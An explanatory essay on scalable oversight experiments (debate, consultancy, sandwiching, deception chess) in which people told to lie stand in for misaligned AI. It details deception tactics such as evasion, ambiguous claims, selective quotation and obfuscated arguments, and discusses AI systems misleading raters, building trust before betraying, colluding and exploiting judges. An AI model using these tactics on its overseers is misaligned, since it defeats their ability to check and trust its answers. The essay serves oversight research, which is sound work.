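# People instructed to lie as stand-ins for misaligned AI in oversight experiments

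## Why oversight experiments ask people to lie

In AI safety research, scalable oversight refers to methods for getting correct answers from a system or an expert that knows more than its supervisor. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) explain in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that developers will need such methods because they will have to supervise models that hold important knowledge the developers lack, or that act to mislead them. Researchers have tested several of these methods on people. One person knows the right answer but argues for a wrong one because the experimenters said to, while another, who doesn't know the answer, tries to work out which is right. It is unclear how well the first person substitutes for an AI system with aims of its own, and a good part of the evidence for these methods depends on that substitution.

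Developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers adjust the first model until its answers get high predicted ratings. A rating records what the rater believed, so where raters cannot tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one, training rewards both equally, whether or not the model intends to deceive. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) points out that a system trained on human judgments might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people call best.

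Researchers dispute how large this effect is in practice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a model this way and gave people three minutes to check its answers about a long text. The answers became hardly more accurate, yet in one version of the experiment the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reported major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims, though they call their own empirical evidence partial. The mechanism is better supported than the size of the effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives a form of rater bias that predicts when the learned reward will favour agreement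 over correctness.

### How a debate and a consultancy run

In these experiments, the judge is the less informed person who must decide which answer is correct. The expertise gap is what the expert knows and the judge does not. Experimenters can easily create one by letting only the expert read a text. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues did this with science fiction stories in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). General knowledge is almost no help to a judge who has not read the story.

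In a debate, two experts argue for opposing answers before a judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this procedure as a way to train AI systems and illustrated it with the choice of a holiday destination. Alice recommends Alaska. Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge does not have to think of passports, because each debater has a motive to find facts that undermine the other's case.

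Irving and colleagues' central claim is that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie. One of their examples, given here with round numbers, shows how this could be true even when the judge can check very little. Suppose Alice misstates how many prime numbers there are below a million. Bob makes her give the count for each half of the range. Since her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong, and Bob names it. She then splits that half, and they repeat the process. After about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. If both sides play optimally and the judge makes no mistakes, Alice does best to give the true count at the start. Irving and colleagues say that whether anything similar holds for people arguing in ordinary language is an empirical question.

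A consultancy has only one expert. The experimenters randomly assign this consultant the right or the wrong answer to argue for, and the judge may ask questions before deciding. Suppose the question is whether the captain in a story abandoned his crew. The judge asks for the passage in which the captain leaves. The consultant quotes it accurately but leaves out the next page, where the captain comes back with help, and there is no opponent to point this out. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which a lone expert argues for the wrong answer half the time. They used it as the baseline for debate, which did better.

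### Why people sit in for AI systems

In 2019, Irving and Askell proposed debates with two human debaters and a human judge because they thought natural-language debate was well beyond the AI systems of the day. Using people meant that research on how well humans judge would not have to wait for better machines. By 2023 this reason had weakened, and Michael and colleagues ran GPT-4 as a debater alongside people. They still based their main results on human debaters, many of them from the New York University debate team, because they wanted the strongest debaters they could get. They call these people a proxy for future, powerful AI systems.

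Experiments can also use people because a person can be given the same incentive to mislead as an AI system, whatever the state of the technology. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020), in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, consider hiring a physicist to answer physics questions and paying according to how good the answers look to a layperson. The physicist then has an incentive to write lazy and incorrect answers that read well, as would an AI system with superhuman knowledge of physics if its reward were based on lay ratings. If laypeople can find rules that reliably get helpful answers from the physicist, developers can use similar rules to train the AI system, but if they can't, getting helpful answers from the system will probably be difficult too.

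A design called sandwiching gave experiments of this kind a common form. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, suggested choosing a task at which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The less able group then tries to get work from the model that matches what the more able group could get, without relying on that group's skill. Her examples include people who cannot program overseeing a model that writes code, and people who know very little economics or physics overseeing one that answers long questions in those fields. Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into an experimental protocol. In an example they borrow from Cotra, people without medical training try to get reliable health advice from a model that has absorbed large amounts of medical research, debunked research and social media chatter. Clinicians take part only at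 the end, when they grade the result. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to users who ask a model for software that they can neither fully specify nor reliably check.

Bowman and colleagues assume good will in every human role. Their non-experts are "well aligned" and lack only skill or knowledge, and their experts make a good-faith effort to evaluate. Only the model might be able to do the task well and still not do it. Michael and colleagues, who describe their study as a variant of sandwiching, put a person in the model's place. That person would presumably also act in good faith unless the experimenters did something to change that.

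### Would it work on a human?

Using people as stand-ins suggests a quick test for any proposed way of controlling AI, which is to ask whether it would work on a human. A 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten raises this question in response to Nicholas Decker, an economics blogger who had argued that AI alignment would go like aviation safety, with engineers patching faults one by one as they appear.

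In the essay, Decker falls into Hell and becomes the slave of demons, most of them less intelligent than he is and all of them extremely slow. He writes their grimoires and summarizes their email. They beat him when he makes a mistake and beat him harder when he tries to escape, until he stops doing either. Then he overhears a plan to make a million copies of him and of each of his dozen or so friends, and to give the copies super-strength. He asks three demons how they intend to keep control. The first expects beatings to keep working. The second wants to wait until strong slaves exist and experiment on them. The third is counting on insurance policies that slave traders will have to buy. Decker asks whether the slaves might obey while they are weak and revolt once they are strong. The third demon hits him with a club, believing that this corrects the thought.

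The demons' method plainly fails on Decker, which is a reason to distrust it elsewhere, though not proof, since the essay itself concludes that AI falls somewhere between airplanes and people. Decker is a good test subject because he does not share the demons' values and gains by hiding that. His months of obedience are no evidence about what he will do later, because a loyal servant would have behaved the same way. If someone who wished the demons well were in his place, the beatings would look like a complete success.

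Most experts whom a researcher can hire are much closer to the well-wisher than to Decker. People tend to tell the truth when nothing in particular pushes them to lie, a tendency that can be called default honesty. It makes possible a false pass, in which an oversight method succeeds on people only because they already share the supervisor's values. Even a "method" of asking an expert and believing the reply can produce a false pass. If 95 experts in 100 know the answer and give it truthfully, the judge will be right 95% of the time. (The numbers are invented, but Barnes and colleagues set their own target for judges at above 90%.) That accuracy comes entirely from the experts' knowledge and honesty, and the method would be worthless on an expert who wanted to mislead the judge.

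A failure in the human test is therefore more informative than a success. But failures can also mislead, because some methods need things that only software can do. Barnes and colleagues wanted to let a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate, so that the opponent could not change the meaning of a claim after someone attacked it. People can't be copied, so in one version for human players, the debaters go back and replay the debate whenever an answer surprises them. A debater who expected to lose could use this rule to stall indefinitely, and only an expectation of good-faith play prevents it. Barnes and colleagues defend the shortcut by saying it only imitates a mechanism they believe would give machines the right incentives. That seems reasonable, but it also means the trial can't run without some honesty from the participants.

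### The instructed adversary

To test oversight against dishonesty, experimenters usually use instructed adversaries, people told to argue for an answer they know is wrong. This keeps an oversight method from passing the test just because the judge trusts the expert. In a consultancy where the expert defends the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always believes the expert will be right only half the time, no better than chance. In a debate, the judge hears a case for each answer and so can't simply believe the expert.

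Researchers use much the same method with machines. Bowman and colleagues expect that even a normally helpful model is likely to show "capable misaligned behavior" when it has to defend the wrong side of a debate. The behavior may not be capable, though, because assigning the side guarantees only that somebody argues for the wrong answer, not that they argue for it as well as they could.

Irving and Askell saw this problem early, in a small game they had built. Two debaters look at a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them has to lie about which it is. The judge sees only the rectangles the debaters draw on the picture and, at the end, one true pixel from each debater. The honest debater won most of the time in informal play, but Irving and Askell did not trust the result, because a judge could ask each side to spend fifteen seconds naming as many details of the picture as possible.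 The honest player would do this easily and a human liar would probably stumble, for reasons that might not carry over to an AI system. They also worried that specialists debating each other may never have learned to build a misleading but consistent story and may be "experts only in trying to tell the truth". They warned that honesty might win in an experiment with randomly chosen debaters even though more practised debaters would have learned to lie successfully.

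These doubts matter because the case for debate depends on how honest debaters fare against the best available lie. If honest debaters beat clumsy or half-hearted liars, that is weak evidence that they would beat a system that has found the strongest deception it can. The instruction to lie determines which answer experts defend, but it may not remove their default honesty, and they may still argue for the wrong answer the way an honest person would.

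## What an instruction to deceive changes and what it leaves in place

Residual honesty is whatever part of default honesty still limits a person's deception after the instruction to deceive. The argument for worrying about it has four steps:

1. People tend to be honest.
2. An instruction to deceive changes the answer they defend and leaves their dispositions alone.
3. Those dispositions make their lies easier to catch.
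4. So the accuracy that judges reach in an experiment overstates how well the method would do against an adversary without those dispositions.

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes this kind of adversary, a powerful AI system that pursues something close to its reward and doesn't care about norms or people's welfare. The argument is plausible, but there is a serious objection to each step.

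### Where the argument could fail

The claim that people tend to be honest is about averages, and about situations in which they gain little by lying. Experiments can pay people to lie and measure how much of this tendency remains. Researchers can also choose whom they hire. Michael and colleagues hired mostly competitive debaters, who regularly argue for sides they didn't choose. It's less clear that this practice prepares them to lie, because a debater can argue hard for an assigned side while keeping to the facts. A test of oversight needs people who will also misstate the facts when that would work.

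An instruction to deceive may affect people's dispositions as well as their behavior. Everyone involved has agreed to the deception, so the instruction may suspend conscience quite thoroughly. A poker player who bluffs doesn't usually feel like a liar. The judges in these consultancies knew that the consultant had an even chance of defending the wrong answer, and they learned the right one as soon as the session ended. Someone whose conscience forbids deceiving people against their will might have no qualms about deceiving these judges. In feedback sessions meant to improve play, the researchers advised that a dishonest consultant who is asked for evidence for the other answer can reply that the text contains none. In at least one debate, a participant lied on behalf of the correct answer, since the rules did not forbid it. The opponent exposed the lie, and the judge chose the wrong answer.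 The instruction probably changes habits less, because a person used to answering direct questions directly may keep doing so even without any scruple about lying.

Research on lie detection casts doubt on the idea that reluctant liars are easier to catch. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes a meta-analysis by the psychologists Bond and DePaulo in which people judged truths and lies correctly about 54% of the time. They did no better with college students pretending to have stolen money than with highly motivated liars, such as crime suspects.

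This objection has less force for debate than it seems to. Bond and DePaulo point out that outside the laboratory people detect lies from many kinds of information besides a speaker's behaviour. The communication researcher Timothy Levine puts accuracy at up to 75% when judges know some useful context, according to Social Science Space's *putting the detective work in lie detection* (2015). A judge in a written debate never sees the debater's face and has to rely on claims and quotations. Residual honesty would matter there mainly by affecting which lie a debater chooses, for example whether he leaves out a damaging page or invents an event, and studies of nervous speakers provide little evidence about that choice.

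Even if this is right, an AI system might share part of the handicap. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) measured language models' beliefs before assigning them sides, and found that they were more persuasive when their side matched those beliefs. Arguing against its own beliefs may therefore weaken a debater even if it has no conscience. The questions were subjective and had no known right answer, so the result concerns advocacy more than lying. Michael and colleagues see a related danger in training AI debaters. If developers use only models already trained to be helpful and honest, the dishonest side may be artificially weak. Strong lies could then appear later, when honest debaters have had no practice answering them.

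### What may remain after the instruction

A person told to deceive may do it badly for several reasons, only some of which involve honesty. People hold back when they deceive less effectively than they could, whether from scruples, respect for norms or low effort. Lack of skill doesn't count as holding back, since an unskilled liar may be doing his best.

**Norms of fair play** are the rules people follow because they think a game requires them, such as answering the judge's questions and conceding a lost point. In one debate, about a story with doctors in red and green uniforms, the debater assigned the wrong answer opened by telling the judge that neither answer was correct, quoted the passage that gave the true answer, and admitted that the evidence for part of the assigned answer was sparse. The debater may have been this candid out of a sense of fair play, but admitting the question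 writer's mistake could also have been a sensible way to argue, because the judge's job was to guess which answer the writer had marked as correct. If fair play was the reason, the same person should be equally candid when defending a right answer, and should become less candid once the experimenters say that concealment is allowed.

**Limited effort and skill** can lead debaters to miss passages, make thin arguments and give up early. One debater, who had to argue that only the royal family of an alien people survived, ended by writing "judge have you considered voting for me because it would make me happy". Effort should rise with the reward, while skill should improve mainly with practice. Both should affect a person's honest debates as well as the dishonest ones, although lying may need more of each. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write their speeches, so the experimenters released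 both speeches together to keep the judge from using the delay as a clue.

A debater told to lie may do it badly from lack of skill or from scruples about lying. Both inflate the judge's accuracy, but they lead to different predictions about stronger AI systems. If both debaters become more skilful, the better lies and better rebuttals may partly cancel out, whereas removing a scruple about lying helps only the liar.

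**Conscience** here means reluctance to wrong the judge. It might lead a debater to mislead through omissions and accurate quotations rather than outright falsehoods. But a clever liar without scruples might do the same, because an opponent can't easily refute an accurate quotation. A better sign of conscience would be a change in behaviour when the judge has more to lose. If experimenters deducted money from judges for wrong answers, while keeping the rules and the liar's reward the same, people limited by conscience should deceive less, and people limited by skill should do about as well as before.

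One consultancy shows how hard it is to read motives from a single transcript. The consultant had to convince the judge that a Russian spy sold weapons to two Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans, when in fact the spy meant to use the Cubans as scapegoats. When the judge asked what someone defending the other answer would cite, the consultant gave damaging evidence by describing how the Cubans were arrested and weapons were found. A scruple or a sense of fair play could explain this. It could also have been a tactic, since the feedback sessions recommended seeming cooperative towards a suspicious judge, and this judge went on to choose the wrong answer.

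Participants told to lie also **have no goal beyond the game**. A participant may want to rank well on a leaderboard, but has no reason to care whether the judge still holds a false belief about a science fiction story next week. An AI system with aims of its own could answer truthfully for months to gain trust and lie only when a decision mattered. It could also cooperate with the other debater. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) lists the assumption that both debaters will faithfully compete as a limitation of its debate experiments. No single transcript would show whether a person has such a goal. Experimenters could secretly promise a participant a large prize if judges believe a particular falsehood, then look across sessions for truthful play that builds trust before the lie. Even a brilliant liar with no conscience would normally have no reason to play this way in a debate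 study, so not seeing this strategy there isn't evidence of honesty.

### How much could holding back inflate accuracy?

A simple formula connects holding back to the accuracy that an experiment reports. Let $h$ be the share of dishonest sessions in which the expert holds back. Let $s$ be the judge's accuracy in those sessions and $d$ the judge's accuracy in the other dishonest sessions. The observed accuracy on all dishonest sessions is then

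$$a = hs + (1-h)d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = \frac{a-hs}{1-h}.$$

Assuming the people who held back would otherwise have lied as skillfully as the rest, $d$ is the accuracy the judge would have had if nobody had held back.

Judges in the study by Michael and colleagues were right in 60% of consultancies with a dishonest consultant, so $a = 0.60$. Suppose, using invented numbers, that consultants held back in 30% of these sessions and that judges got 90% of those right. Those sessions then account for $0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.27$ of the observed 0.60. The remaining 0.33 comes from the other 70% of sessions, so the judges' accuracy against consultants who were trying to deceive them would be $d = 0.33/0.70$, or about 0.47, slightly below the 0.50 expected from guessing.

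The effect on the overall figure is half as large, because half of the consultants were honest. Overall accuracy was 74%, which implies that judges were right in about 88% of the honest sessions. Averaging 88% and 47% gives about 68%, so in this example holding back inflated the result for consultancy by about six points.

Nobody has measured $h$ or $s$. With $s$ still at 90%, the overall figure would fall to about 72% if consultants held back in 10% of dishonest sessions, and to 59% if they held back in half. The sampling error is also large. The study had 96 human consultancies, of which roughly 48 would have been dishonest, so a 95% confidence interval around the 60% extends about 14 points in each direction, which is as large as the correction from 60% to 47%.

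The calculation also assumes that judges would have trusted honest consultants just as much if the dishonest ones had lied better, which is probably wrong. Judges learned the right answer after every session, so better lies would have given them reason to become more suspicious. They might then have caught some of those lies but also rejected more true answers.

Levine explains ordinary lie detection with a similar mixture. He argues that judges do slightly better than chance because a few people lie very badly and usually give themselves away, while most people lie well. If half of all statements were lies, 16% of liars always gave themselves away, and judges guessed about everyone else, the judges would be right 54% of the time on average, which is the figure in the meta-analysis. Levine's transparent liars lack skill, but a minority who gave themselves away because of scruples could produce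 the same average.

### Comparing debate with consultancy

Someone deciding whether to rely on a method needs to know its absolute accuracy, but someone choosing between debate and consultancy needs to know only which does better, and holding back may distort that comparison much less. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. If holding back inflated both figures equally, debate would keep its ten-point lead. Debate would fall behind only if its figure were inflated by over ten points more than consultancy's. In the example above, where consultancy falls to 68%, debate would have to fall by more than 16 points.

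Dishonest debaters would have to have held back often for debate's lead to disappear. Every debate has a dishonest side, so the formula applies to all debates, with $a = 0.84$. The worst assumption for debate is that judges were right every time the dishonest debater held back, which makes $s = 1$. Even then, and with no consultants holding back, about 38% of dishonest debaters would have to have held back to erase the lead. If consultants held back as often as in the example, the figure rises to just over half.

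Debate could make the inflation smaller, because an opponent can quote a damaging passage even if the liar wants to hide it. In a consultancy, the judge may learn about the passage only if the dishonest consultant is willing to reveal it, so the consultant's scruples matter a great deal. Judges failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant in 52% of the consultancies they got wrong.

But an opponent could also make the inflation larger. A half-hearted lie might pass unnoticed in a consultancy, while in a debate the opponent points out the error, and Michael and colleagues found that judges usually turned strongly against a debater caught in an obvious lie. Holding back would then hurt dishonest debaters more than dishonest consultants. Some lies may also work by leaving the opponent unable to rebut them. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters could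 often build long arguments with a fatal error that neither side could locate. The honest debater knew the conclusion was false but couldn't show the judge where the reasoning failed. If debaters avoid such arguments because they seem unfair or take too much work, debate benefits from their restraint, while consultancy doesn't because it has no opponent. This finding shows that instructed liars can be very effective, but also that judges' accuracy might fall further in debate than in consultancy if all of them were.

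The percentages above do not account for Irving and Askell's worry that debaters may never have learned to lie well. If they haven't, even the accuracy against debaters who tried their hardest is too high. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their dishonest debaters may have missed winning strategies or given up too easily. They add that this is hard to check by reading the debates, because a reader would have to invent a better lie and then guess whether the honest debater could have answered it. Their task also gave liars no prejudices to exploit, since judges began 91% of debates within five points of even odds. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which reports five experiments with 507 people on debates about scientific and technological discoveries, warns of "judge hacking", in which an AI system learns to exploit a judge's beliefs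 and biases.

### Other biases, some in the opposite direction

Honest debaters make limited efforts too, and this lowers the judge's accuracy. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater defending the right answer failed to present important evidence when it was needed. If presenting that evidence had led judges to the right answer every time, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 91%. This gain of about 7 points is an upper limit, since many of the debates had other problems, but it is comparable to the inflation in the consultancy example. An AI debater that never overlooked a useful passage could make debate work better than it does with people, unless the liar improved just as much.

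The experimenters also warn judges that lies are common. Barnes and colleagues told judges that exactly one of the two players was trying to be helpful and make true claims. In ordinary conversation, according to Levine's (2014) truth-default theory, people presume that what others tell them is basically honest. An instructed liar therefore has a harder job than a liar nobody suspects, and may fail despite trying their hardest. Warnings can also make judges reject true answers. A test with lies in half the sessions may be too pessimistic for a supervisor whose experts rarely lie. If only one consultant in ten were dishonest, the same rates of 88% with honest consultants and 60% with dishonest ones would give an overall accuracy of 85% instead of 74%.

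A debater can also fail to deceive because the assigned answer is hopeless. One debater had to argue that a woman's claim to an asteroid rested on her grandfather having bought it for her. The opponent quoted the woman herself, who explained that the law gives a small enough asteroid to anyone living there. The debater replied that she must be lying and maintained this for the rest of the debate without finding any evidence. By the end, the judge was 99% confident in the right answer. Nothing in the debate suggests that the debater was reluctant to lie, so anyone who took every failed lie as a sign of residual honesty would overestimate how honest debaters remained.

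A real deceiver could choose when to lie, so it wouldn't have to defend a hopeless answer. Some newer designs let the expert choose an answer for this reason. Suppose a lone consultant faces 100 questions and its lies would succeed on 40 of them, which is the rate at which dishonest consultants deceived the judges. If it had to lie every time, the judge would be right on 60. If it could tell in advance which lies would work, it could lie on those 40 and tell the truth on the rest. With 88% accuracy when the consultant tells the truth, the judge would then be right on only about 53, even though the consultant lied on fewer than half the questions.

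## Exploratory trials with physics debates and chess advice

Researchers ran the first trials of debate with people to find out how it fails, and did not try to measure how often. Honest players usually won the cat-or-dog picture game that Irving and colleagues built, but the play was informal, and they may have won only because nobody had yet found a lie that would win. Researchers at OpenAI looked for such lies in the second half of 2019.

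### Physics debates at OpenAI

Barnes and colleagues had two people who understood a physics problem debate it before a judge who didn't. One defended the right answer and was honest throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse answer. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the judge has to decide whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. It stays the same, because floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water. Judges knew that exactly one player was trying to be truthful, and had at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The team published no measured rate to compare with their target of over 90%.

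The team had started with a more conventional design. Debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, would judge the transcripts. The team planned to compare these judgments with those of people who had seen no arguments and people who had read a single explanation that might be right or wrong. The second comparison is close to a consultancy in which the judge asks no questions. The team dropped the plan partly because the workers rushed, but even very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour and could talk to the debaters did not reliably find the right answer.

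From then on, the team held debates until one failed, described the failure as precisely as they could, wrote a rule to block it and debated again. Barnes later told Daniel Filan, on his AI safety research podcast, that this was people pretending to be the models and that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for it. People on the project did most of the debating, which probably made the liars more determined than outside volunteers would have been, because the team was trying to break its own rules and a successful lie was a research result.

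The dishonest debaters' simplest tactic was evasion. In a debate about melting ice, the honest player asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest player avoided answering by pretending not to understand and asking a question back. Judges struggled to track which objections the debaters had answered, and each side often ended up repeating its most compelling point.

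Dishonest players also won without saying anything false, by breaking the problem down in the wrong way and then making true claims that led, within that breakdown, to the wrong answer. Honest players seemed to do worse when they had to spend the debate attacking such a case than when they could build their own. Someone reluctant to say false things could also argue this way, so the liars could have won these debates without completely giving up their default honesty.

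The team responded by structuring the debates. Both players wrote their cases at the same time, using two to four claims and at most 250 characters, and then objected to each other's cases. A player could concede or contest an objection. One contested objection became the subject of the next round, and this continued until the dispute was narrow enough for the judge to assess. The judge decided the whole debate based on the last round. To be conservative, the team let the dishonest player choose which objection to pursue.

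Such short texts made it easier to exploit ambiguity. One liar argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, the displacement does increase, but the water need not spill. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement doesn't increase, though the water would spill if it did. The liar could defend whichever step the opponent attacked by choosing the meaning that made that step true. The honest player could try to explain the trick to the judge, but this didn't work reliably with so few words.

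The team meant to solve this problem with cross-examination, which lets debaters question an earlier copy of their opponent. The copy dates from when the opponent wrote the disputed words, so it doesn't know which step is now under attack and can't pick the convenient meaning. If it answers "only the ice", the honest player attacks the step from displacement to spilling, and if it answers "ice and air", the honest player attacks the claim that displacement increases. The honest player can also repeat the question about ten times and, if the answers vary, show the judge a contradiction.

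The rule also has some theoretical support. Irving and colleagues had shown that a debate between perfect players lets a judge with limited time settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. Cross-examination extends this to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long. But both proofs assume players with unlimited computing power.

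### Good faith between opponents

When human players get a surprising answer, they replay the debate instead of questioning a copy, so a game could take exponentially long. It finishes quickly only if both players make a "good faith effort to abide by the spirit of the ..." and tell each other enough outside the debate that neither is continually surprised. The dishonest player therefore has to be honest with the opponent about the game while lying to the judge about icebergs.

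Barnes and colleagues also proposed a version that depends less on trust. Each side has two people, and one from each side leaves the room. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his meaning, she can challenge him. Bob's partner then reads only what the players had written up to the disputed words, and answers the same question as Bob. Alice's partner sees both answers and guesses which came from Bob's partner. If the guess is correct, Alice's side wins the debate. The team hadn't tested this version when they described it. A reader pointed out that a side that expects to lose should challenge as soon as it can, even if a wrong guess would lose it the debate, because a blind guess is right half the time.

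The trials needed players to act in good faith, which limited what the team could learn from them. A player who has agreed to respect the spirit of the rules won't search hard for ways around them, while a misaligned system might. The team worried that cross-examination could create new ways to force a draw through delay or confusion, and that it rewards a debater for coordinating with its own copies in ways that are hard to predict. Cooperative human players are unlikely to reveal either problem.

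### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that they had no fix for long arguments whose fatal error neither debater can locate. They called these obfuscated arguments.

The earlier debate about counting primes can illustrate this if the players have limited abilities. In that version, Bob could tell which half of the range Alice had miscounted. Suppose instead that both know the true number of primes below a million, but within that range they can count primes exactly only in stretches of about a thousand numbers and have to estimate the count in longer ones. Alice overstates the total by eight. When Bob asks for the count in each half, she adds about half of the excess to each estimate, so both look equally plausible. Bob has to guess which half to pursue, and guess again at every later step.

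After ten halvings they reach a block small enough to count. If Alice's estimates are good, only about eight of the thousand or so blocks contain an error, so Bob has less than a 1% chance of exposing her, although he knew from the start that her total was wrong. (The numbers are invented, but Barnes and colleagues describe a counting game that works this way.)

The judge can't simply reject an argument because the opposing debater says it contains an error she can't locate, since a liar can say the same about an honest argument. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and an expert is 99% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that every step holds is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Whether the argument is honest or not, any step the judge checks will almost always turn out to be fine. When Barnes and Christiano laid out one honest argument about physics, it had around 30 steps before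 it was half complete. At the steps where the two sides differed most, one side gave a claim a probability of about 100% and the other gave it 96%. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only for conclusions that the debaters have the computing resources to verify, a much narrower range than the proofs had implied.

Barnes had already run into the problem while playing both sides of a debate about how far water would squirt from two pipes. She believed that without friction the distances had to be equal, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and its water would go further. As the honest debater, she was pretty sure the argument was wrong but couldn't point to the flaw. Because she played both roles, the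 lie didn't depend on hiding anything from the opponent.

Obfuscated arguments may also require very little dishonesty. In Barnes and Christiano's recipe, the debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the assigned answer is right and has about even odds of being true if the answer is wrong. He argues that the claim is true and that it implies his answer, then defends the claim in the same way. He never needs to know that a particular step is false. Someone who would hate to invent a fact might do this comfortably, so a debater's remaining reluctance to lie probably protects judges less against obfuscated arguments than against fabrication. Judges could still be protected if debaters make only a limited effort, because these arguments take work to build.

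It's unclear how serious the problem is in practice. Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had studied. But Barnes told Filan that the team had "eyeballed" a number of them and moved on, and that the finding was "really not very solid". Michael and colleagues later found that obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem in their debates about stories. Barnes wanted somebody to test whether people can tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones. She added that a negative result might not be very convincing, because people don't usually think this way but could become good at it if they trained for debate.

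### Chess advisers who deceive

A chess game gives liars more time than a ten-minute debate does, and a computer can check afterwards how good their advice was. In *Deception Chess*, Zane (2023) reported the first game of a volunteer project meant to model people who take advice from AI systems that may be lying. Alex, a weak player, faced a chess program and consulted three stronger players, two of whom secretly wanted him to lose. His rating was very roughly 800 to 900 on the US Chess Federation's scale, compared with 1500 to 1600 for the advisers. Zane, the honest adviser, estimated the program's rating at 1200 to 1300. The four discussed the moves in an online chat for about two and a half hours.

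Alex won but didn't work out who was lying. He thought there was a 70% chance that aphyer, one of the deceivers, was the honest adviser. Aphyer had planned to build trust by being almost entirely honest and betray Alex later, but the program played so badly that the game ended too soon. Aphyer thought another fifteen moves would quite likely have been enough to sabotage Alex.

Aphyer's most consequential lie helped Alex. At move 21 the advisers seemed to agree that a queen move was strong, but aphyer made up a worry that the queen might get trapped, and Alex played a more cautious move. Computer analysis later showed that the danger was real and that the queen move could have lost the game. The other deceiver, Adam Yedidia, kept recommending a king move that everyone else thought was terrible. He felt unable to withdraw it because he was posing as an honest adviser, who wouldn't let people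 he knew to be liars change his mind.

Alex's win is weak evidence that he could resist good deception. Both deceivers were willing to lie and gave sound advice early on to avoid exposure, but they mainly lacked time and an accurate view of the board. Aphyer thought they had played the role too badly for anyone to learn much about a superhuman AI from the game. Alex deserves some credit for judging moves instead of advisers and avoiding positions that looked risky. He found it much easier to evaluate suggestions than to come up with moves. But suspicion also made him reject good advice. Near the end, Zane recommended a pawn move that would have led to a simple win, and the others distrusted it because it looked like a sacrifice.

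The second game had a wider skill gap, and the player, Max, lost. He was new to chess, and his advisers were rated roughly 1900 on Chess.com. They could barely discuss anything beyond the next move or two with him, so they argued from general principles, and the honest adviser found it harder than the deceivers to justify his suggestions. With time running out, one of the deceivers urged Max to capture a rook, which would let his opponent take his queen. The honest adviser insisted that this was a horrible blunder, but Max captured the rook immediately.

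Afterwards, Max said he was sure that the adviser who had suggested the capture was lying, though he hadn't realised there were two liars. He lost despite identifying a liar, and Alex had won after trusting one, so catching a liar is evidently different from making the right decision, at least when the player is short of time. Max had also misread the notation and played moves that nobody had recommended. The organiser thought this confusion and the time limit made the game less realistic. One reader objected that such mistakes belong in the test because preventing them is part of an adviser's job.

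Willis's *AI debate* (2023) used single chess positions, which gave readers more time for each decision. Willis wrote the parts of an honest and a deceptive AI adviser and let readers question them. One reader, who estimated his online rating at about 1450, questioned both at length and chose the deceptive adviser with about 75% confidence. The move it recommended turned a clear advantage into a clear disadvantage. The deceptive adviser had defended the move with a line in which White does come out ahead in material, and the reader could not see why Black was still better, even after studying the position with a computer. The reader never asked the honest adviser about that line. The advisers only answered questions and did not respond to each other, so the setup was closer to two consultancies side by side than to a debate.

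In Willis's other position, the two advisers did argue with each other, and three readers all preferred the weaker move. This was a less impressive deception, because the moves were close in strength and the case for the better one was poor. Willis remarked that crafting a deceptive narrative can be a challenge. The honest one seems to have been difficult too, since a strong player dismissed one of the honest adviser's points as "total nonsense", although it was what Willis really thought.

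There were too few games to estimate how often such deception works. *Deception chess*, an appeal for volunteers on Chess.com, noted that few people had signed up, especially few skilled enough to advise. In a later comment on *Deception Chess*, the organiser said they had never got beyond two games.

### When the liars lose

If an instructed liar wins by exploiting a rule, the rule has a flaw, regardless of the liar's scruples. The physics debates established several such failures but did not measure how common they were. If the liar loses, a stronger lie may still exist. For example, if dishonest debaters had lost 60 debates in a row, we could say with 95% confidence that their chance of winning another was below about 5%, provided they kept playing the same way against similar judges. That limit would not apply to a strategy none of them had tried.

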